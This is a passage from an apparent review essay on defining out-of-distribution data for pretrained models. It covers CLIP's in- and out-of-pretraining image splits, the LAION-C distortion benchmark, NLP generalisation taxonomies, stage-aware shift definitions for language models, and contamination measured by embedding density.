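| OfficeHome | 90.9 | 88.5 | 63.9 | 61.9 |
| PACS | 97.7 | 97.8 | 87.2 | 92.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 63.5 | 93.4 | 19.9 | 83.2 |
| VLCS | 92.5 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 92.4 |
| Average | 84.7 | 91.0 | 57.1 | 75.8 |

CLIPood is 6 points behind the oracle on the IP images and 19 points behind on the OOP images. Most of this gap comes from TerraIncognita, the wildlife camera dataset. Without it, the gap shrinks to 0.4 points on IP and 7.6 on OOP. On OfficeHome, CLIPood beats the oracle on both IP and OOP images.

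The oracle's accuracy falls by 15 points from the IP half to the OOP half, even though it was trained on images from the test domain. The OOP images are therefore harder for reasons other than an unfamiliar domain, such as small objects and wrong labels. The drop also reflects anything CLIP had learned badly, since the oracle started from CLIP.

The methods compare differently once the datasets are split. CLIPood beats a combination of two older methods, MIRO and model parameter averaging, on the undivided datasets (78.1% to 77.7%), but the two tie at 57.2% on the OOP images. Ordinary fine-tuning does worse than CLIP with no fine-tuning, averaging 71.1% against 79.0% on the IP images and 47.0% against 48.1% on the OOP images. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly preserve what the model learned in pretraining and add little to it. The low accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained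 from scratch supports the point about pretraining. With parameter averaging, it scored an average of 28.0% on the undivided datasets, against 73.6% for CLIP with the same method, though the two networks also differ in design.

### Is the split circular?

One objection is that the OOP images are simply the ones CLIP gets wrong. Zero-shot CLIP chooses the class whose caption is most similar to the image. The alignment score is that same similarity for the correct class, so a low score makes a wrong answer more likely almost by definition. The team also chose the threshold based on where accuracy rises, so the images on either side of it were bound to differ in accuracy.

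CLIP still classifies many low-scoring images correctly, because the correct caption only has to score higher than the others. On PACS, zero-shot CLIP classified about 905 of the 1,065 OOP images correctly. Scoring each image by the probability that CLIP gives to the correct class takes the competing captions into account. This score also predicted accuracy, but its scale varied between datasets, so no single threshold would have suited them all.

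Teterwak and colleagues have a better defence, which is that they measure alignment before fine-tuning and accuracy afterwards. Fine-tuning could have taught the model to recognise the images it had been getting wrong, but it mostly did not. The definition of the score does not guarantee this result, so it is a finding about fine-tuning. The oracle's 75.8% accuracy shows that the network can learn many of these images from suitable examples.

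Their counts for PACS allow a closer check of whether "out-of-pretraining" marks images that fine-tuning cannot help with. If it does, CLIPood should correct a smaller share of CLIP's mistakes on the images with that label than on the IP half.

| PACS images | Zero-shot CLIP wrong | Of these, corrected by CLIPood | Zero-shot CLIP right | Of these, CLIPood got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-pretraining | 211 | 70 (33%) | 8,410 | 179 (2%) |
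| Out-of-pretraining | 160 | 62 (39%) | 905 | 15 (2%) |

CLIPood corrected a slightly larger share of the OOP mistakes than of the IP mistakes. Once we know whether zero-shot CLIP was right on a PACS image, knowing whether the image is IP or OOP barely helps us predict how CLIPood will do. The objection is therefore largely correct for PACS, although the dataset has only seven classes and CLIP makes few mistakes on it. Averaged over all five datasets, CLIPood improved on zero-shot CLIP by 9.0 points on OOP images and 5.7 points on IP images, though it had many more mistakes to correct in the OOP half.

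The team also fine-tuned DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without text, and OpenAI's CLIP, and tested both on the same halves. DINOv2 scored 87.4% on the IP half of OfficeHome and 58.9% on the OOP half, almost the same drop as the model used to make the split, so the split reflects more than that model's quirks. The team suggests that the networks behave alike because they all learned from similar web images. But DINOv2 never learned to match images with captions, so it is at least as likely that many OOP images are hard for any network, because the object is small or the label is wrong.

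The split is useful for testing whether a new fine-tuning method adds anything to a particular pretrained model. For that purpose, "well aligned" and "poorly aligned" would be more accurate labels for the two halves, because they imply nothing about the contents of LAION.

### Building distortions that are rare on the web

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, set out to build images that web datasets would not contain. They argue that ImageNet-C, the standard test of corrupted photographs, no longer counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) for models trained on such datasets, because noise, blur, fog and compression damage are common in pictures on the web. A high score on ImageNet-C may then show only that a model trained on blurred photographs. The team's replacement has six distortions, which they made deliberately artificial:

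- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with another picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels, like a broken video signal.
- Vertical Lines redraws the photograph as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with up to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
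- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

The team applied each distortion at five levels of intensity to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which gave 131,040 test images. They merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, because people cannot choose among a thousand categories. The team intends the result as a covariate shift.

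The team tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw 600 distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and had 2 seconds after each image to click on one of 16 icons, for a total of 11,400 trials. The practice images had different distortions so that people couldn't get used to the test distortions. People earned a small bonus for high accuracy.

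The best model, a large vision network called EVA-G, averaged 67.5%. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, GPT-4o scored 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and the average person 47.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 19.9%, compared with about 6% for guessing. The table shows the results for each distortion, in per cent. Its last two columns come from a separate experiment, in which the team further trained ViT-H (a large CLIP model pretrained on LAION and fine-tuned on ImageNet) on 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the same distortions.

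| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H | ViT-H after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |

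People and the best models do about equally well on the first three distortions, and the models do much better on the others. Li and colleagues describe this as a change from a few years ago, when people easily beat models on distorted images.

The models do not seem to succeed in the way people do. To compare their mistakes, the team used error consistency,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong about the same image, and p_e is how often that would happen by chance given their accuracies. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The values stayed below about 0.45. The strongest stickers hide more than 90% of the object, so models that still answer correctly are probably using what remains of the background, such as water around a boat.

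### How far is LAION-C from LAION?

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that their images are further from LAION than ImageNet-C's are. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, and easily found similar images. This supports their criticism of ImageNet-C, but they report no equivalent search for glitch art or photo mosaics, both of which people make and share online. A freely available program inspired their glitch effect. Even a style found in only one in 10,000 images would have 40,000 examples in LAION-400M.

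Next, they compared accuracy on LAION-C with accuracy on a version of ImageNet-C reduced to the same 16 classes. Models did well on ImageNet-C and much worse on LAION-C, so they inferred that LAION-C is probably more OOD. But they had chosen the distortions in LAION-C to be hard. They started with a larger pool, found that models coped well with the simpler distortions, and picked more challenging ones. They then adjusted the intensities until either people or a standard vision model did no better than guessing at the highest level. Because they designed LAION-C to produce low accuracy, that low accuracy can't also be evidence of distance from LAION.

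The remaining evidence is a direct comparison of image features using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features that a neural network, the encoder, extracts from two collections of images, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices that describe how the features vary together, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when the two collections have the same averages and covariances. Li and colleagues found an FID of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

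This is the best of the three arguments, because it compares the images themselves and does not depend on anyone's accuracy, but the result does depend on the encoder. The original FID uses a network trained on ImageNet, whereas the team used a CLIP model. If CLIP became insensitive to blur because so many web photographs are blurred, its features for blurred and sharp photographs will be similar, and ImageNet-C will look close to LAION. That result may be useful for studying CLIP, but it is not a neutral measurement of the images, and another encoder could give a different ratio. The FID of 70 for LAION-C also cannot be compared with the 50 that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for ImageNet-A, because the two values come from different encoders.

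FID also compares whole collections. LAION contains all kinds of pictures, whereas LAION-C shows only 16 kinds of object, so there would be some distance between them even without distortion. Li and colleagues give no FID for the undistorted photographs, which would have shown how much of the FID of 70 comes from the distortions. A high FID also wouldn't rule out a small group of web images very like those in the test. The evidence supports the claim that LAION-C is less typical of LAION than ImageNet-C is, but doesn't show that LAION contains nothing similar. Li and colleagues state as fact that models have not encountered the distortions in training when they describe the design, but say only that this is likely when they discuss the results.

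The distance from LAION is also irrelevant to some of the models tested. The two best, both from the EVA family, trained instead on merged collections of 30 and 38 million images. EVA's training also hides parts of each image and has the network fill them in. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why such models do well on partly covered images. If so, a distortion can be absent from the dataset and still resemble one applied during training. The evidence is mixed, because BEiT-v2, which trains in a similar way, scored 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

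The scores give some indirect support to the team's view. On ImageNet's sketches and renditions, models trained on web data do far better than models trained on ImageNet alone. But on LAION-C, a medium-sized network pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%, while one of similar size pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet scored 47.1%. The comparison is rough because the first network divides images into coarser patches, but web training gives no obvious advantage here, as one would expect if the web had few such images.

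### Difficulty is not distance

Both strategies rely at some point on the assumption that unfamiliar images are the ones models get wrong. Li and colleagues argue that if a model solves a test almost perfectly, either the model generalises very well or the test is not strictly OOD. Their own results show why the two cases are hard to separate. A CLIP model scored 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard, a pattern that must be rare on the web, so an image can be strange and still easy. Familiar images may also be hard. ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs chosen because a network got them wrong, and many of them may be quite close to a web model's training data.

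Training a model on the distortion helps to show why it scored low. If the distortion has destroyed the information needed to recognise the object, training cannot recover it. ViT-H rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, so its earlier failures were mostly due to a lack of training on that distortion. At the highest intensity, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0% on Vertical Lines but only from 14.7% to 47.7% on Mosaic, where much of the information may be gone. The paper's results by intensity for Geometric Shapes and Stickers do not match its averages for those distortions, so the gains on them are less certain. The oracle serves the same purpose for DomainBed. It scored 83.2% on the OOP wildlife pictures, which shows that CLIPood's 19.9% is not due to unrecognisable images.

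Even a large gain from practice on labelled examples does not prove that the pretraining data lacked such images. LAION might contain thousands of pictures made of coloured strokes whose captions never mention the object shown. The labelled examples would then teach the model to connect such pictures with the objects they show, which the captions did not.

Some researchers have redefined OOD so that it does mean difficulty. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, wanted to compare people with models, and people have no fixed training set from which to measure distance. They used earlier experiments in which people classified images with 65 combinations of distortion and intensity, and scored each combination by

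Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u,

where l_d and l_u are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, on the logit scale, and s_u is the standard deviation of the accuracies on undistorted images. With invented numbers, if people average 95% on clear images (a logit of 2.94) with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 50% on blurred ones (a logit of 0), then Δ is about −5.9. The team sorted the combinations into four groups, which they call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. In the last group, people did no better than guessing.

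This is a sensible way to compare people and models on equally hard images. People's mistakes depended more on the level of difficulty than on the type of distortion. But the scale measures difficulty for people and doesn't take any model's training data into account. Luminance Checkerboard cuts the average person's accuracy to 53.1% but barely lowers the accuracy of the best models, so it could be "far-OOD" on this scale whatever those models had trained on. What Xu and colleagues measure as "far-OOD" is therefore unrelated to what a paper about training data measures under the same name.

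### Real use and later models

It is also unclear whether a good score on artificial distortions predicts accuracy on natural shifts. No camera produces a photograph covered with 1,000 stars and circles. Li and colleagues intend the distortions as a stand-in for surprises that nobody can list in advance, and they chose several to test a particular skill, such as recognising an object that is partly hidden. They compared the ranking of 40 models on LAION-C with their ranking on ImageNet-C, which is also artificial, and found moderate agreement (a Kendall's τ of 0.66), but they did not test whether LAION-C scores predict accuracy on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to earlier synthetic distortions was a weak guide to robustness to natural shifts, and stranger distortions seem unlikely to be a better guide. The OOP images, although their name is misleading, have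 the advantage of being real pictures of the kind that people might want to classify.

Later researchers have used LAION-C mainly as a very hard test. In *Back to Source*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) studied methods that adjust a model while it is in use, without labels. Their starting model scored 16.2% on LAION-C and 49.8% on the most severe version of ImageNet-C. Their method raised the LAION-C score to 26.3%. The LAION-C scores cannot be compared with the original averages, because the team used only the third of the five intensities. They did not need a test outside LAION, because their model had trained on ImageNet, for which ordinary blur and noise are also shifts. They count the distorted LAION-C photographs as in-distribution, because they use the term to refer to the classes that the model knows.

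A test built to lie outside the pretraining data may end up in the training data of later models. LAION-C and its code are free to download, with a request that nobody use the test for training except for analysis. As with ImageNet-C, such a request does not stop a program from collecting the images. Judging by ViT-H's gains, a model trained on labelled copies could score above 90% on Vertical Lines, and its developers might mistake this for robustness. Whether LAION-C lies outside the pretraining data therefore depends on which dataset was used and when it was collected. LAION-C is more likely to lie outside LAION, which researchers collected before the test existed, than outside web data collected after 2025. For newer models, researchers could invent further distortions once training has finished, although they would still have to check that nothing similar was already on the web.

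## Which training stage should a language model's test be compared with?

Li and colleagues could compare LAION-C with a single pretraining dataset, LAION. The language models behind chat assistants learn from several datasets in turn, so a test can resemble the data from one training stage but not the data from another.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns from requests paired with good responses. Preference training, reinforcement learning or both usually follow. In preference training, people or other models compare two responses to the same request, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind more often. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

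A language model can learn about sorting from a web page about sorting numbers, a request for a sorting function with its answer, or a pair of competing answers. These are very different kinds of text, used at different stages of training, so anyone who calls a test out-of-distribution (OOD) for the model has to say which stage's data it differs from.

### Where a shift lies

Hupkes and colleagues classify experiments by the locus of the shift, meaning the two distributions it lies between. They distinguish pretraining data, training data and test data, and count any fine-tuning after pretraining as training.

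| Locus | Which data differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Train–test | Training and test data of a model trained in one stage | A translation model trains on short sentences and is tested on long ones |
| Finetune train–test | Fine-tuning and test data of a pretrained model | A model fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles has to summarise CNN articles |
| Pretrain–train | Pretraining and fine-tuning data, while the test matches the fine-tuning data | A general translation model is adapted to medical texts and tested on them |
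| Pretrain–test | Pretraining and test data, usually with no training in between | A pretrained model answers exam questions from a prompt |
| Multiple | Pretraining and fine-tuning data, and also fine-tuning and test data | A model pretrained on web text is fine-tuned on questions in English and tested in Swahili |

The locus determines which part of training an experiment can evaluate. A pretrain–train experiment tests whether the pretrained weights are a good starting point for learning something new. A finetune train–test experiment tests whether fine-tuning produces a model that can handle data unlike its fine-tuning data. If a model is tested after pretraining without any fine-tuning, only pretraining can explain the result.

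These names would have made the charts in Awadalla and colleagues' question-answering study clearer, because their label "OOD" covers two kinds of shift. For the models fine-tuned on SQuAD, the shift to the other datasets is a finetune train–test shift. For the zero-shot models and those given solved SQuAD examples in the prompt, any shift is between pretraining and test.

### Shifts that nobody checked

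Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" when researchers claim to test generalisation but neither check that the test differs from the training data nor cite earlier work showing that it does. They give three reasons for this. Sometimes what linguists know about language makes the shift plausible. Sometimes the researchers cannot get the training data, as with many models tested on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. Sometimes the researchers have the data but publish no extensive comparison. The review cites the papers that introduced GPT-3 and PaLM as examples of this last case.

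To see how common this was, the team searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, for papers whose title or abstract contained a form of "generalise" or "generalisation". They classified 619 experiments from 449 papers. Most of the experiments compared the test with the training or fine-tuning data. The share of assumed shifts was unexpectedly high and had risen over the previous few years, which the team calls a move in the wrong direction. Most assumed shifts occurred in pretrain–test experiments, which were also becoming more common.

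This is probably because researchers who fine-tune a model can compare the test with their own fine-tuning data and ignore the pretraining corpus. Researchers who test a pretrained model directly can compare the test only with the pretraining corpus, which is usually enormous and often secret. An assumed shift may be real, but if nobody has checked it, a high score could mean either that the model generalises well or that the test resembled its training data.

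The published version of the review, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700 experiments. Neither version includes research after 2023, so the share of assumed shifts may be quite different now. The search would also have missed papers that test language models on new tasks without using the word "generalisation", as well as company reports published elsewhere.

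One approach is to name the training corpus before building the test. GenBench (2024), a workshop on generalisation in language processing, asked participants to produce versions of existing tests that lie further from a particular training corpus. It chose three public corpora (C4, RedPajama-Data-1T and Dolma) and three tests, including HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Each entry needed at least 200 examples and a method for measuring the shift. This approach measures the shift instead of assuming it, but only relative to pretraining data. An assistant pretrained on Dolma also learns from fine-tuning data, and a test far from Dolma may be close to the fine-tuning data.

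### Out-of-distribution for one stage

Hupkes and colleagues' scheme has only one place for everything between pretraining and the test, so it cannot separate SFT from preference training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give every stage its own distribution. An input x is OOD with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data. One way to make this precise is

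p_k(x) < τ_k,

where p_k(x) is the probability of x under the data of stage k, and τ_k is a threshold chosen for that stage. Another is to estimate which region the stage's data covers and check whether x falls outside it. An input is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD for at least one stage that is "operationally relevant" to the task.

The paper gives no method for deciding which stages are relevant, and the choice can change whether an input is OOD. A passage from a novel, for example, may be common in pretraining and rare in preference data. If every stage counted, many ordinary inputs would be OOD for the model as a whole.

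Wang and colleagues also distinguish three levels of observability. A stage's distribution is fully observable if researchers have a representative sample of its data, partially observable if they have only summary statistics or an unrepresentative sample, and unobservable if they have no sample. The level can differ between stages of the same model. For example, a university team might fine-tune a company's model on a public set of instructions. Anyone could then check whether a test is OOD for the fine-tuning stage, but if the company kept its pretraining data secret, they could only guess whether the test is OOD for pretraining.

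The paper uses these definitions to argue that no adjustment to a model can handle every OOD input, so systems also need to look things up, use tools and check their own answers. The definitions do not depend on that argument.

The stage-aware definition covers only inputs, whereas Hupkes and colleagues compare inputs together with their correct outputs. This is a weakness because two stages can teach different responses to the same input. On a web page, the line "What is the capital of France?" may come before another quiz question, but in SFT data it comes before an answer. The question could be common in both datasets, and so in-distribution (ID) for both stages, even though the correct continuation has changed. Hupkes and colleagues would call this change a label shift.

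### Sorting tests by source and subject

Two other schemes compare a test with the kinds of text in the training data. The first comes from research on data mixing, which studies how much of each kind of text to use in pretraining. If the training data consists of n domains with distributions P₁ to P_n, a mixture has the distribution

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_nP_n,

where the weights w_i add up to 1. A survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, sorts evaluations into three types. In a matched evaluation, the test has the same domains as the training data in similar proportions. In subset coverage, it has only some of them. In an OOD evaluation, the test domains don't overlap with the training domains, or look similar but differ substantially in source, task format, language or style.

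Chen and colleagues warn that such results are hard to compare because studies define "domain" differently. Most researchers define domains by source, such as Wikipedia or a code repository, but some group texts by topic. Suppose a model trains on an encyclopedia and a news archive that both contain articles about medicine, and is then tested on questions from a medical exam. The test is OOD for pretraining if domains are defined by source, but a case of subset coverage if they are defined by topic.

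Belotti, Dadda and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs on Entity Disambiguation in Tables*, classify tests by both source and subject. Their task is to link a name in a table to the right entry in a database. For example, "Paris" might refer to the capital of France or a town in Texas. A test is "in-domain" for a system trained on data from the same source about similar subjects, "moderately out-of-domain" if only the source or only the subject differs, and "out-of-domain" if both differ.

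Each label applies to a test paired with a system, so the same test can have different labels in different columns. The table shows percentage accuracy on three of the tests. The tables in HardTables were generated from a database, those in TURL-2K come from Wikipedia, and those in BioDiv come from biodiversity research.

| Test | Alligator | TURL | TableLlama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardTables, round 1 | 88.9 (in) | 40.0 (moderately out) | 78.7 (moderately out) | 85.4 (unknown) |
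| TURL-2K | 60.2 (moderately out) | 71.2 (in) | 90.5 (in) | 91.0 (unknown) |
| BioDiv | 56.7 (out) | 81.1 (out) | 95.1 (out) | 97.5 (unknown) |

Belotti and colleagues mark GPT-4o's results "unknown" because they could not relate its training data to the tests, which is better than assuming a shift. They were less careful with Dagobah, which gets the labels "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" even though it follows hand-written rules and has no training data.

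TURL and TableLlama both do better on the out-of-domain biodiversity tables (BioDiv) than on their in-domain test. GPT-4o also gets the highest of its three scores on BioDiv, so the biodiversity names may be easier to identify. As with images, a test's distance from the training data does not determine how difficult it is.

The labels for TableLlama also cover only part of its training. Its developers made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 on tables, and the study compares the tests with those tables. Biodiversity is new relative to the fine-tuning data, but Llama 2's pretraining data may have included a good deal about animals and plants.

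### One coding problem, four schemes

Wang and colleagues illustrate their definition with a coding instruction in an unusual format. Suppose a test asks for a function that checks whether a word is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same backwards. The pretraining data contains thousands of such functions. But the request is a form with fields for the function's name, input and expected output, and an empty field for the program. No sentence in it asks for anything, whereas the programming requests in the SFT and preference data are all in ordinary sentences. The model describes the form instead of writing the function.

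Suppose the request in another test is an ordinary sentence, but the model must write the same function in a programming language that appears nowhere in the training data. The model writes a program that does not run. The two failures have different causes and need different remedies, but some schemes give them the same name.

| Scheme | Palindrome problem as a form | Palindrome problem in an unknown language |
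|---|---|---|
| Hupkes and colleagues | Finetune train–test shift | Finetune train–test shift |
| Wang and colleagues | ID for pretraining, OOD for SFT and preference training | OOD for all three stages |
| Chen and colleagues, compared with pretraining | Subset coverage if domains are topics, possibly OOD if they are formats | OOD if domains are programming languages |
| Belotti and colleagues, compared with SFT | Moderately out-of-domain | Moderately out-of-domain |

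The label "finetune train–test" correctly marks a difference between the fine-tuning data and the test. It doesn't show whether pretraining could have made up for that difference, because Hupkes and colleagues mostly reserve the pretrain–test locus for models tested without further training. If the experimenters also examine the change from web text to supervised fine-tuning data, the locus becomes "multiple" for both problems, so it still doesn't distinguish them.

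The form and the request in an unknown language also share the label "moderately out-of-domain", because it covers either a new kind of source or a new subject. The form presents a familiar subject in a new kind of source, while the request presents a new subject in a familiar kind of source. The label therefore can't show whether the model lacks practice with the format or knowledge of the language. Stating source and subject separately would fix this.

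If the domains are topics, the data-mixing labels help indicate what the model knows. "Subset coverage" then means that pretraining included programs like the one requested, so a failure is less likely to be due to missing knowledge. But the scheme was designed for pretraining mixtures, and applying it only to pretraining leaves out the stage at which the model learned how to respond to requests.

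The stage-aware names separate the two cases most clearly. When a model fails on an input that is ID for pretraining but OOD for SFT, Wang and colleagues conclude that it failed to follow instructions, not that it lacked knowledge. Developers might then add requests in new formats to the SFT data, whereas for the unknown language they would need to supply documentation or train the model further on code. The conclusion is a reasonable first guess, but the labels don't prove it, and Wang and colleagues report no experiment that tests it. Teterwak and colleagues showed with images that a model can train on something without learning it well, and the same may be true of palindrome functions.

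Three simple experiments would provide better evidence. If the model succeeds when asked for the palindrome function in an ordinary sentence, it could already write the function. Giving the pretrained model, before SFT, the first line of the function and letting it continue would test pretraining directly. Finally, one could fine-tune the assistant on forms that ask for unrelated programs. If it then fills in the palindrome form correctly, unfamiliarity with the format was probably the main problem.

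### Stages affect one another

Giving each stage its own label can suggest that the stages are more separate than they are. Even pretraining may not have a single distribution, because developers sometimes change the mixture as training proceeds. Multilingual models, for example, often use a "temperature" T to give rare languages more weight. If p_i is language i's share of the available text, its share in training is

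p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

At T = 1, each language's share of the text stays as it is, and higher values make the shares more equal. Chen and colleagues report that mmBERT's developers raised T from 1.43 to 2 and then to 3.33 during training. If there were only two languages and one made up 1% of the text, its share in training would rise from about 4% to 9% and then to 20%. Whether a sentence in that language is rare in the pretraining data would therefore depend on the stage of pretraining.

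Later training can also make a model worse at what it learned earlier. Belotti and colleagues further trained TURL on both rounds of HardTables and two other datasets. Its accuracy on the first HardTables test rose from 40.0% to 74.5%, but its accuracy on the Wikipedia tables, which match its original training data, fell from 71.2% to 53.5%. They still label the Wikipedia test "in-domain", which is correct for the original training but not for the most recent. TableLlama, a much larger model, scored almost the same on the Wikipedia tables before and after further training.

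Preference training depends on SFT in a more direct way. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sets out the standard method, which rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. In the ideal case, the trained model gives response y to request x with probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

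where π_ref is the probability under the reference model, r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after SFT the model is 1,000 times more likely to describe the palindrome form than to fill it in. Preference training then gives the completed form a reward 2 points higher than a description, with β set to 0.5. This improves the odds of completing the form by a factor of exp(2/0.5), or about 55, so the model is still about 18 times more likely to describe it. The finished assistant fails mainly because of SFT, even though the preference data rewarded the right behaviour.

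The responses in the last stage also change while the model trains. Zhao points out that people compare responses from one version of a model, and training then produces a version that responds differently. If people tend to prefer detailed answers, for example, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the assistant may start to write longer answers than any that people compared. The requests may stay the same, so there would be no shift under a definition based on inputs, even though the reward model is now scoring responses unlike those people compared. For this stage, writers should state whether they mean the distribution of requests or of responses, and if responses, at what point in training.

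### Choosing a threshold

The stage-aware definition also needs a threshold τ_k, and Wang and colleagues do not say how to set it. A threshold on the raw probability of a text works poorly because that probability shrinks with every added word. If each word of an ordinary 100-word request has a probability of 0.5 given the words before it, the request has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A strange ten-word request whose words each have a probability of 0.1 has a much higher probability, 10⁻¹⁰. Averaging the log probability over the words gives the ordinary request the higher score, but the result then depends on the averaging as well as the threshold.

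In practice, researchers replace the probability with a score and choose a convenient cutoff. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff, as is common, so that 95% of held-out in-distribution texts pass. About one in twenty texts from the training source therefore counts as out-of-distribution.

The choice of score can matter even more. Hofmann and colleagues tested several scores on a model trained to summarise BBC articles. With the cutoff set to pass 95% of BBC texts, a score based on the average embedding of an article's words also passed 92% of articles from a CNN and *Daily Mail* collection. The team's own score, which does not average away differences between individual words, passed only 13%. Both scores passed almost none of a collection of chat conversations, which are much less like news.

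Hofmann and colleagues could tell that their score was better because they knew where each article came from. Someone who applies such a score to a pretraining corpus of unsorted web pages usually has no such information to check it against. The label is therefore more reliable for texts that are obviously different than for borderline cases, where a measurement would be most useful.

### The prompt and the scoring rule

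An image test can often keep the task fixed and change only the picture, but a language test also has to state the task in words. Hupkes and colleagues note that the same sentence might be labelled negative in a test of sentiment and positive in a test for toxic language. Adding an instruction removes the contradiction by making the two inputs different. But the instruction's wording and layout then become part of the input, so they can also be familiar or unfamiliar to the model.

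Zhao therefore describes a language benchmark as a combination of three distributions:

Q_eval = Q_prompt × Q_format × Q_score,

for the prompts, their format and the way the answers are scored. The formula is only schematic. Multiplying the three suggests that they vary independently, which they often don't. In the palindrome test, the form determines where the program has to go, and the scoring software may look only there. An assistant that writes a correct program below the form would then get no credit, though a human reader might accept it. The score would reflect the placement of the answer as well as the ability to write the program.

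Belotti and colleagues' tests show how easily a label can hide such changes. TableLlama was trained on tables with a special marker between rows. To fit more text into its limited input, the team removed this marker from the test prompts and abbreviated another. They also replaced the lists of possible answers. In the original Wikipedia test, almost 600 of the 2,000 names came with only one option, the correct one. In the new version, about 91% had at least 45 options. Belotti and colleagues still call this test in-domain for TableLlama because the tables have the same source and subjects as its fine-tuning data. TableLlama still scored 90.5%, but if it had done badly, the label would have wrongly suggested that nothing about the test was new to it.

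## When does a language benchmark count as part of the training distribution?

Developers usually check whether a language model has trained on a benchmark by searching its training data for copies of the test questions. Even if they find none, the questions may still be in-distribution, like the held-out part of a randomly split dataset.

Suppose a benchmark includes the task of writing a Python function that reverses the vowels in a word. The training data might contain that exact task, a reworded version, a Java program that does the same thing, or only other short programming exercises. Any of these could raise the model's score, but a search for exact copies finds only the first.

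### How much training text surrounds a question

In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) use the strictest possible definition, counting a query as in-distribution if it comes directly from the training corpus and as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Even a light paraphrase of a training sentence is OOD, so the label is a poor measure of how familiar a text is. The team therefore also measures how densely training text surrounds each query.

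They cut the corpus into short segments and turn each segment, and the query, into an embedding. The kernel density estimate (KDE) at a query x_q is

KDE(x_q) = (1/n) Σ_i K_h(x_i, x_q),

where x_1 to x_n are the embeddings of the training segments. The kernel K_h gives each segment a weight that shrinks with its distance d from the query. A Gaussian kernel, for instance, gives a weight of exp(−d²/(2h²)), and the bandwidth h determines how close a segment must be to count. At a distance of 0.3, a segment has a weight of about 0.01 if h is 0.1, and 0.84 if h is 0.5. Nearest-neighbour similarity, which researchers used to compare CLIP's training images with its tests, depends on a single training item. The density also reflects how many similar items there are.

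To test the measure, the team planted test questions in a model's training data. They took 1,000 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase each one three times. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for two epochs (passes through the data) on about 100,000 other multiple-choice questions plus up to three paraphrases of each chosen question, with or without an exact copy. Accuracy on the chosen questions rose with the number of paraphrases, even without exact copies, and including exact copies raised it further. The density at those questions also rose and reliably predicted accuracy.

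However, a leak had a modest effect. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained the model on only the test questions, it needed more than 30 epochs to get nearly all of them right. They therefore warn against completely dismissing a benchmark result because of unproven contamination, at least for models of about this size.

Planted paraphrases are an extreme case, so the team also studied natural variation in the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. They divided it into about 3.5 billion overlapping segments of 50 words and tested Pythia 6.9B, a model trained on it. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For 10,000 segments from the Pile, perplexity fell clearly as the density of the 1,000 nearest segments rose. When they calculated density from a random sample of the corpus instead, the trend was weak and in the opposite direction. The team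 suggests that a text moderately close to many random texts is not especially close to any particular text.

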